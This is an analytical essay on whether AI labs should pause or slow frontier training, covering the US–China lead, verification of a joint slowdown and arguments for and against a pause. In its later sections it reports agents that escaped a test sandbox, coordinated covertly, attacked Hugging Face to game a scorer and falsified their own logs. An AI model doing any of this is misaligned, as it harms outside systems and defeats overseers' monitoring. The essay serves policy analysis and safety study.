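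A limit on growth erodes the American advantage in computing power more gradually than a one-off cut. If American computing power doubled each year while China's grew 2.5-fold, the advantage would fall from 16 times China's computing power to about 8 times in three years. If China's grew fourfold, the advantage would fall to 2 times, and the lead without drafting would be only 3.25 months. The United States could therefore keep such a limit for much longer if China stayed short of chips.

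Limits on automated research are harder to assess, because the ratio of chips is little help here. If American companies stopped using AI agents to do research and Chinese companies didn't, the Chinese laboratories might find better algorithms faster, and the figures above would overstate the American lead.

*Delayed release.* In the second scenario, laboratories keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it at once. A Chinese laboratory that learns from it catches up seven months later, in August. If the American laboratory holds the model until July, the Chinese one catches up the following February, thirteen months after the original was finished. The Chinese laboratory would have caught up at about that time without copying, so a longer delay would add little.

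ChinaTalk concludes that delaying release would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. The public could easily think the gap had shrunk. If the American laboratory held its model until October and the Chinese one still arrived in February, customers would see a four-month gap, although the laboratory's real lead was thirteen months. American companies would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

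The company can still use the unreleased model to help build the next one, so this scenario is not a slowdown of development. Some copying would also continue through theft and gossip.

### How good are the estimates?

Other estimates of the present gap are fairly close to ChinaTalk's.

| Who | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as ChinaTalk reports | About 7 months on average |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months |
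| Mint | About 6 months |
| David Sacks | 6 to 9 months |
| Amodei | 6 to 12 months |

The figures for Sacks and for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, come from 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Mint's figure comes from its own *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The researcher Kyle Chan gave a less precise estimate in written testimony to a House committee, putting the gap at several months or more. The agreement among these estimates is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, since some of these people may well be relying on the same tests.

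Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the gap closer to nine months, in the middle of Amodei's range.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, instead cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. That figure is consistent with a gap of several months, because when models score close to full marks on a test, a better one can lead by only a point or two, even if its rival needs half a year to catch up.

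The estimate of 13 to 14 months without copying is much shakier. In the formula for the growth of effective compute, with computing power growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, a sixteenfold advantage is worth

ln 16 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.02 years

or about 12 months. If algorithms improve sixfold, it is worth 10 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* counts a tenfold advantage as one to two years, which would make a sixteenfold one worth between 14 and 29 months. So the lead without copying could be anything from ten months to more than two years, and the value of copying is just as uncertain.

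Scott Alexander concluded in an essay that rules requiring laboratories to publish safety policies and test for dangerous abilities cost too little to affect the AI race. His argument is convincing for those rules, but it does not apply to a long halt in training.

American laboratories are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. ChinaTalk warns that Chinese firms can buy access through resellers, and that hiding the reasoning does not hide the code a model writes or the tools it uses. Copying may therefore remain easiest in programming, the skill that matters most for automated research and cyberattacks.

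If these defences work, the lead should grow, which gives American companies more time. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would no longer slow China too. mtslive's *America First* argues that pacing American laboratories would probably also slow open models in the rest of the world. This is true only while those models borrow from American ones.

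Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that a bigger lead would make the United States willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing makes people seize on any sign of Chinese strength, including strengths that have little to do with frontier models. The goal of getting ahead first can then justify putting off regulation forever.

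Her objection is hard to answer as long as nobody says how much delay they would accept. A government that set a limit of, for instance, half the measured lead could at least be held to it. The two countries' goals also differ more than the word "race" implies. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to pursue self-sufficiency in chips and lower costs, and China leads in AI for physical machines. If Beijing mainly wants robots and factories, it has less reason to rush to the frontier when America slows. It might also get more military or industrial use out of a slightly weaker model than America gets from a stronger one, so a lead measured in months of capability could overstate America's security.

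### What would hold a joint slowdown together

A joint slowdown avoids the problem of going first, but each party has to believe that the others are keeping to it.

*Verification* has to establish that declared chips are doing permitted work and that there are no undeclared ones. For declared chips, a laboratory could keep a log of its training run and save copies of the model at regular intervals. An inspector would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from one saved copy, and check that she arrived at the next. If a tenth of the log were false, thirty random checks would miss it only about 4 percent of the time:

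0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. A single data centre of that size is difficult to hide, but an inspector who relied on sales records would not know about smuggled chips, which the Institute for Progress estimates make up about a fifth of China's supply. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, but an inspector would also need to know what the chips were doing.

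The speed of detection and restarting matters too. If inspectors take two months to discover a secret training run and everyone else takes another month to restart, the cheat gains three months. A country with a seven-month lead could tolerate that, but an American laboratory only three months ahead of its nearest rival could lose its whole lead. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest current equivalent to such inspectors, and they do not report to rivals or foreign governments.

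*Relief from competition law* matters mostly for agreements between companies. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Congress could write an exemption for AI safety, or the Justice Department could say in advance that it would not challenge a particular agreement. If the government imposed the limit, the companies would not need to agree with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far avoided the problem by slowing down separately, and the laboratories have not agreed on a common limit.

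Export controls have had the clearest effect. New Commerce Department rules make it much harder for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. Remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power. By the earlier conversion, losing all remote access would add about 1.3 months to the American lead, and losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to about 2.8 months.

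Tencent's president has already said that its model training will slow. The largest Chinese companies have stockpiles of chips, and smaller ones may rent computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Chinese substitutes are still some way off. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that the memory maker CXMT has started producing a type of chip that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but can use only a fifth of its output.

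These controls give the United States more room to slow down on its own, but they may also make an agreement less likely. The experts in Global Times describe the whole American debate about slowing down as a way of containing China, and Amodei tends to ask for cooperation and tighter controls in the same essay, which makes it easy to read the debate that way.

The US–China dialogue has produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September, and a promise of further talks. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit anyone's training. President Trump has shown little interest in a limit, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

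Britain's proposed G20 compact would bring in more countries. The G20 includes the United States, China and most other large economies, and Britain holds its presidency for 2027. But the group works by consensus and cannot punish a member that breaks a commitment. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, is not a member.

China might also restrain its own companies without any agreement. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Beijing will do when a Chinese laboratory builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted that this would happen before the end of 2026. Mythos so alarmed the White House that it effectively began requiring approval for frontier models. A Chinese equivalent could attack Chinese computers as easily as American ones, especially if its developer let anyone download it, as many Chinese companies do with their best models.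 If Beijing reacted as Washington did, both countries would hold back releases to protect themselves, without having to trust each other to do the same.

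## The argument for continuing under safety commitments

Competition is only part of the case for carrying on. Some people would want the laboratories to keep building even if every rival agreed to stop tomorrow, because they think a halt would cost lives or make AI more dangerous in the end. At its strongest, their argument has five premises:

1. *Delay forgoes large benefits.* Advanced AI could prevent a large share of all deaths, so every year without it is expensive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both argue this.
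2. *Safety research needs capable models.* Nobody can learn to control powerful AI by studying weak AI. Amodei, Bostrom and the AI researcher Nora Belrose have made versions of this claim.
3. *Careful developers at the frontier improve the practice of others.* This belief led Amodei to found a frontier laboratory.
4. *Good safeguards can keep the remaining risk acceptably low.* Amodei believes this, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the danger was never large.
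5. *A halt would be unworkable or worse.* Belrose made an early case for this, and Amodei agrees.

If all five premises are true, laboratories should keep scaling and keep their safety commitments. But some of the premises are stronger arguments against a permanent ban than against a short pause. Even if AI will bring large benefits at a tolerable risk, a six-month pause could be worthwhile, provided it lowers the risk enough to justify the delay. A rough calculation gives the size of the reduction needed.

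### 1. Delay forgoes large benefits

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) quantifies the same idea. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since 170,000 people die every day.

In his simplest model, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence reversed ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that figure would rise to about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone instead. Building it then raises average life expectancy if

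(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it, which is a different question from whether to wait a year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of the world's population. If advanced AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay gives each person now alive, on average, a 0.75 percent chance of dying before it arrives. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a universally fatal outcome by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.25.

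The exact figure is a little lower, because the people who die while waiting might have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a cut of 0.38 points is enough. Other assumptions, with some invented numbers, change the result more:

| Assumption | Cut in risk that pays for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
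| AI would cure diseases but not ageing, so the people it saves gain 10 years each, while a catastrophe costs the average person 40 | 0.19 points |
| AI would prevent every death, and 100 billion future people count as much as the living | 0.06 points |

In the last row, a catastrophe destroys about 13 times as many lives as it would if only people alive today counted, so a much smaller cut in risk justifies the delay. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years if everyone who might one day live across the galaxies counts.

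A pause in training might also delay the benefits by less time than the pause itself lasts. Medical researchers could keep using existing models, and new drugs have to go through clinical trials however quickly AI invents them.

Bostrom also models when to launch superintelligence, assuming that safety work shrinks the risk by a fixed fraction each year. He finds that long waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and safety work progresses at a moderate speed. But his results change a lot with the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 percent and shrinks by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic version of the model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

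The assumed death rate matters too. In the basic version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400) and r is the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. That gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it is more than three times the rate at which people currently die. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year. With Bostrom's death rate, people should launch when the risk reaches about 19 percent, after eight months. With the actual rate of 0.75 percent, they should wait until it reaches 6 percent, which takes about eleven years. The right answer is somewhat shorter than that, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years rather than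 months.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to Bostrom's whole analysis. He points out that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work emphasised, and counts people's well-being but very little else that they care about. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

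Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. One could also reply to Häggström that nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to a delay. But one of Bostrom's footnotes shows another problem with his method. He lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so the model treats a 97 percent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Hardly anyone would think it right to kill 97 people so that three could live for 1,400 years.

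Häggström worries that policymakers will take the paper literally. One influential reader, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised it in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

Delay does harm, as the argument for continuing assumes. For people now alive, though, a year of delay is as bad as less than one percentage point of added risk, so the argument depends on whether a year of extra safety work can reduce risk by that much.

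### 2. Safety research needs capable models

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that models were still too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study.

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, made a similar argument from history. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, AI safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, which she thought did little good and may have misled people. They made progress once they could work with real language models, for instance by training a model to give more of the kinds of answers people rated highly. She expected a pause to bring back that stagnation. She also argued that safety and capability research are almost inseparable, so it may be impossible to stop one without hindering the other.

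The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the argument that some dangerous behavior can be studied only in models capable of it. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. No model from 2023 could have done this, so nobody could have studied it then.

But the premise justifies building more capable models only until they are worth studying, and Amodei thinks current models already are. He calls them an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

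He can hold both views because safety research needs capable models and time to study them. Researchers lacked these models in 2023, and now they are short of time because a new generation may arrive before anyone understands the last one. If they need a year to understand a model and a better one comes out every six months, they fall further behind, however informative each model is.

This makes the premise an argument for slowing down. By the earlier calculation, people now alive would lose at most about 1.5 percentage points from a two-year delay. If the delay would "greatly reduce" a risk of, say, 10 percent, it is well worth it. Amodei rejects a halt, but his view of the research supports a fairly long slowdown.

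One argument for continuing is that researchers will learn even more about safety from the next generation of models. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AI with fully general abilities exists, because researchers could then experiment on the real system and use it to help with their work. Safety would improve very rapidly for weeks or months and quite fast for about another year. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until such a system exists and pausing before its full deployment.

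This plan depends on stopping at the right moment, which could be difficult. Bostrom assumes the windfall in his model, and nobody has measured it. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may know enough about its situation to hide its goals or abilities, so researchers could learn less from it than they expect. The developer would also have to hold back its most valuable product just as rivals were catching up. Bostrom says that any current lead amounts to a few months.

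### 3. Careful developers improve the practice of others

Amodei calls this the *race to the top*. He argues that a company which adopts a safety practice and still succeeds shows that the practice is commercially viable, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing out. His main evidence is that rivals become interested in a practice once recruits turn them down for lacking it. He thinks customers and the press sometimes create the same pressure. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and says people underestimate it because it works without anyone planning it.

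Some practices have spread in this way. At least eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators on the day Anthropic made it. But the copies can be weaker than the original, as with OpenAI's assessors, whose assignments are narrower. Weaker commitments have spread too, since several laboratories have now loosened or dropped their pledges to stop.

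Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Suppose a careful company's example lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 18, but the competition it adds brings advanced AI forward by a year. If safety researchers would have used that year to lower the risk from 20 percent to 17, the risk is one percentage point higher than it would have been without the company. People now alive would get the benefits a year sooner, but by the earlier calculation that is worth at most 0.6 points to them at that level of risk. Nobody knows the real numbers, so Amodei's belief that Anthropic has reduced the overall risk is very hard to check.

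The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the strategy's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, and that this encourages its rivals to run both races. He also considers the safety practices at the "top" woefully inadequate. Job candidates may also praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

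Mowshowitz's best point is that a company could influence its rivals from second place. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Anthropic would then have to show that the extra influence it gains by leading is worth the extra speed. Its record is the obvious evidence. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, but not always.

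In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) used an economic model of when to deploy very powerful AI and found that developers who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Such developers may respond to better safety techniques by deploying sooner instead of waiting for the risk to fall further. Spreading safety techniques therefore doesn't always make the world safer, though shared limits on when to deploy would help.

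### 4. The remaining risk can be acceptably low

Amodei and LeCun both support this premise, for different reasons. Amodei thinks the danger is serious but that developers can reduce it. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on deep learning, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs. He thinks most of the danger that people like Amodei describe is imaginary.

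On 1 October 2026 Fortune published an interview in which LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he blamed the year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face did what people had designed them to do, and that better isolation could have prevented the attack. He worries more that large companies will shape the rules to keep out competitors.

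Yann LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul on 12 October, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces what people already know. Developers can also fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers. Because AI improves gradually across many fields, he does not expect a superhuman system to appear suddenly and take over. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

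LeCun is right that a properly sealed sandbox would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but the worrying part is what the agents did after they got out. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than this one, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sandboxes are also hard to seal, as OpenAI found when it attacked its own systems in September.

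LeCun's exceptions for mathematics and software are awkward because AI research and cyberattacks depend heavily on both. A system could be mediocre at everything else and still speed up the development of its successors or break into a power grid. His comparison with jets also depends on strong standards. Regulators must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground every aircraft of that type after a crash. AI has no equivalent regulation yet, so the comparison supports creating it more than continuing without it.

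LeCun's standing in the field does not settle the matter either, since Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, warned in November that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

Amodei's version is more cautious. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, so he rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling dice with fixed odds. He believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think it could not build AI safely.

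Mowshowitz calls this the theory that operational excellence, with a moderate amount of caution, is enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it. Häggström makes a similar complaint about an earlier essay. Some theorists argue that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to seek power and resist being switched off. Amodei replied that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often such neat stories turn out wrong. Häggström wants him to explain specifically why this one would turn out wrong in humanity's favour. Experience with real systems is some evidence, but neat stories about safeguards can also turn out wrong.

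Amodei also doesn't say what counts as very small. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while Häggström expects most people to refuse 1 percent. Without a number, a laboratory can always describe the remaining risk as acceptable. Even with a number, the laboratory would have to measure the risk well enough to know whether it was below the limit, and Anthropic has often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed the company's own thresholds.

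### 5. A halt would be unworkable or worse

Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would increase the danger because safety researchers would have only weak models to work with, capability would jump when the pause ended, and research would move underground or to countries with laxer rules. She later clarified that she would oppose even a successful global pause, because the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

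Three years later, her predictions have a mixed record.

| Belrose's claim in 2023 | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 could hardly be much better aligned, and existing methods show promise for very powerful models | Doubtful for stronger models; OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor |
| Training is "almost impossible to trick" | Doubtful; training can reward cheating and teach a model what to hide |
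| Capability grows gradually by default | Largely right until mid-2026; Amodei reports much faster progress since |
| Governments will not agree on an international pause | Right so far |
| Better chips cause a jump when a pause ends | Untested; every halt has been short |
| A national pause drives research elsewhere | Untested; no country has imposed one |

Belrose's claim about training matters most because her optimism depended on it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, has access to everything inside the model. She reasoned that it would weaken any secret plan to harm people, since such a plan would not help the model earn a better score. But some bad behaviour does raise the score. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack their grader, and if a similar attempt succeeded during training, gradient descent would reinforce it. Training can also teach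 a model to hide its reasoning, which is why OpenAI keeps its automated scorers from reading that reasoning. These examples do not show that models have long-term secret plans, which was the case Belrose considered, but they do show that access to a model's internals is not enough to make training safe.

She also did not foresee that laboratories would pause on their own and keep working with their strongest models. During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI used agents to find holes in its security. Such a pause gives safety researchers better models to work with than GPT-4, at least for a while. A halt lasting many years could still bring the stagnation she feared.

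In 2023 some of Belrose's critics suggested that a national pause could be a stopgap on the way to international rules. She replied in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire* that calling a national pause a stopgap does not ensure that a global one will follow, and asked whether the national pause would be worse than nothing if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* described a related worry, that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. Both points are good reasons to design a pause carefully and enforce it on everyone, but they do not show that every pause would fail.

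Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause when it mattered. If it exempted national security, work could shift to the military, with less openness and more emphasis on weapons. A temporary halt could also become permanent without anyone choosing that, because the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer each time the restart date arrived. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes. Some could happen without a pause, since governments may well militarise AI if the race continues.

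Bostrom thinks government moratoriums and international bans are the most exposed to these dangers, although a well-verified ban could prevent military exemptions. He is much more favorable to a halt in which a leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. That kind of halt needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's delay is roughly of this kind.

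If the United States and China were level in AI when dangerous systems were about to arrive, neither would have a lead that let it pause without falling behind. Bostrom suggests that they might then agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. So even Bostrom, who argues strongly that delay does harm, thinks a short pause could be worth arranging at the right moment.

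## The argument for a pause

Most people who want a pause accept that delay does harm. They doubt that anyone can tell when the right moment for a short, well-timed halt has come, and they don't trust the laboratories to stop when it does. They would therefore halt training first and resume it once someone has shown that it is safe. At its strongest, their argument has five premises:

1. *Developers cannot yet show that more capable systems will stay under control.*
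2. *Capability is growing faster than the means of checking it.*
3. *Voluntary commitments give way under competition.*
4. *A pause can be specified, enforced and ended.*
5. *The public is entitled to decide.*

Someone could accept all five and still disagree about when to pause, because some of the evidence supports stopping now and some supports only being ready to stop.

### 1. Developers cannot yet show that they have control

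In November 2026 four American nonprofits sued five AI companies to freeze the development of more capable models. In their complaint, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic among five firms sued over AI control claims*, they allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". The best evidence for a claim like this is the attack on Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed among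 themselves came from those 198.

On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could find it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched came to use the same place as an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

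The agents were trying to get a passing mark. Within hours they had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check also whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. Either way the effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked whether the agents had used the intended flaw.

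The investigators also found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. OpenAI describes one agent that reasoned that it should not harm a real system, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI identified four failings: the agents cheated for reward, persisted at impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training had reinforced the cheating.

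Yann LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, and much of OpenAI's account supports him. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought but did not run them on this test. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. When OpenAI later gave the models the standard ChatGPT instructions and software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On this reading, one company was careless and should improve its security.

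More than one company was involved. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations, by Google's at three companies and by Meta's at one. But these also happened during tests, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. They are better evidence that companies across the industry contain their models poorly than that the models cannot be contained.

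Better containment would certainly help, but it may not be enough. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring when a laboratory runs so many agents. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would start an attack like this, and a laboratory launches 20,000 agents. It should expect 20 instigators. After a hundredfold improvement it should expect 0.2, and the chance of at least one is

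1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18 percent

for each test of that size. One may be enough, since a single agent's request for help started the board that 1,200 agents used.

The premise concerns what developers can demonstrate, and the incident weakens their case. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, but for weeks they were not. The monitors would probably have worked if OpenAI had switched them on, so the incident doesn't prove that control is impossible. People who agree about how serious the attack was can therefore disagree about what to do. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also called it a warning shot, but concluded that it should strengthen its safeguards and slow progress when they fall behind.

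### 2. Capability is growing faster than the means of checking it

The first note from one agent to others appeared in OpenAI's systems on 12 May. An agent got online on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity that month. OpenAI's security staff did not connect the agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, ten weeks after the first note. The agents took about two days to go from finding exposed Hugging Face credentials to controlling several groups of the company's servers.

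Working out what had happened was slow as well. Even with AI agents doing much of the reading, Wijk and colleagues spent six days and roughly $400,000 in computing credits on about 1,300 very long transcripts. They were describing the behaviour in the transcripts, which is easier than explaining why training had produced it. To explain it, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally someone would also remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changed. A laboratory could well have built its next model before such an investigation finished.

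The transcripts may become less trustworthy. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, some entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All of this tampering was small in scale.

So far, a model's written reasoning has been the best defence. The agents wrote down their plans and even their doubts, which is why investigators could reconstruct their motives and why a monitor would have raised the alarm. But, as Pachocki warned in September, models can do more and more without written reasoning. If the next generation can plan a similar attack without writing the plan down, a monitor that would have caught the July attack might miss the new one. The July result may also overstate how well monitors work, since OpenAI used hindsight to improve the ones in its review.

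The other half of the premise is about speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI models generate 80 percent of the company's code. But code is only an input to research, and if code output grew at a steady rate, it rose about 2.8-fold in the second of those two years. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before is more relevant, but it covers only well-specified tasks at one company. This evidence is not enough to show that AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed and stayed at that pace.

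The increase in code may be more worrying because it makes checking harder. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would now need eight hours to review the larger output with the same care. She would have to either read less carefully or give some of the reviewing to another AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, and that securing and monitoring models would then matter much more.

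Defenders of continued scaling reply that AI can speed up checking too. OpenAI's agents found holes in the company's security that people had missed, and AI tools let three investigators get through more material than they could have read in years. That is true, and the balance could shift toward checking if the tools became reliable.

They can also say that the premise supports pacing rather than a pause, because a slower laboratory gives its safety researchers time to keep up. That may not be enough if the researchers are already far behind. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to understand each model it builds. If it slows down until understanding and capability advance at the same speed, it will always be a year behind. To catch up, it has to advance understanding faster than capability, and a halt is the quickest way to do that. A halt helps only while researchers can still learn from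 existing models, and Amodei thinks they have plenty left to learn.

### 3. Voluntary commitments give way under competition

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to stop. Laboratories have also dropped smaller promises with less notice. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections without first defining the warning tests for the next level, which it had promised in 2023 to do. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. The company left the removal of this promise out of its main list of changes but included it in a marked-up copy of the policy.

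The record of late 2026 counts against the premise, since competition evidently didn't prevent every act of restraint. Anthropic delayed training its next model, though no published rule required it to. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the use of one inside the company. OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

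Supporters of a pause answer that a company that stops voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied with its own progress. It announced the delay eleven days after a stock-market listing that raised $81 billion, so it could afford to wait six weeks. A company that was short of money or had just lost its lead might decide differently.

Even if voluntary promises are unreliable, a law could make them binding. It could forbid a laboratory to train a stronger model without specified safeguards, and the company could not rewrite that requirement when it became expensive to meet. Someone who wants a pause must therefore also argue that nobody yet knows which safeguards would be adequate, and so which ones the law should require. That claim is about control and checking, so it depends on the first two premises.

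### 4. A pause can be specified, enforced and ended

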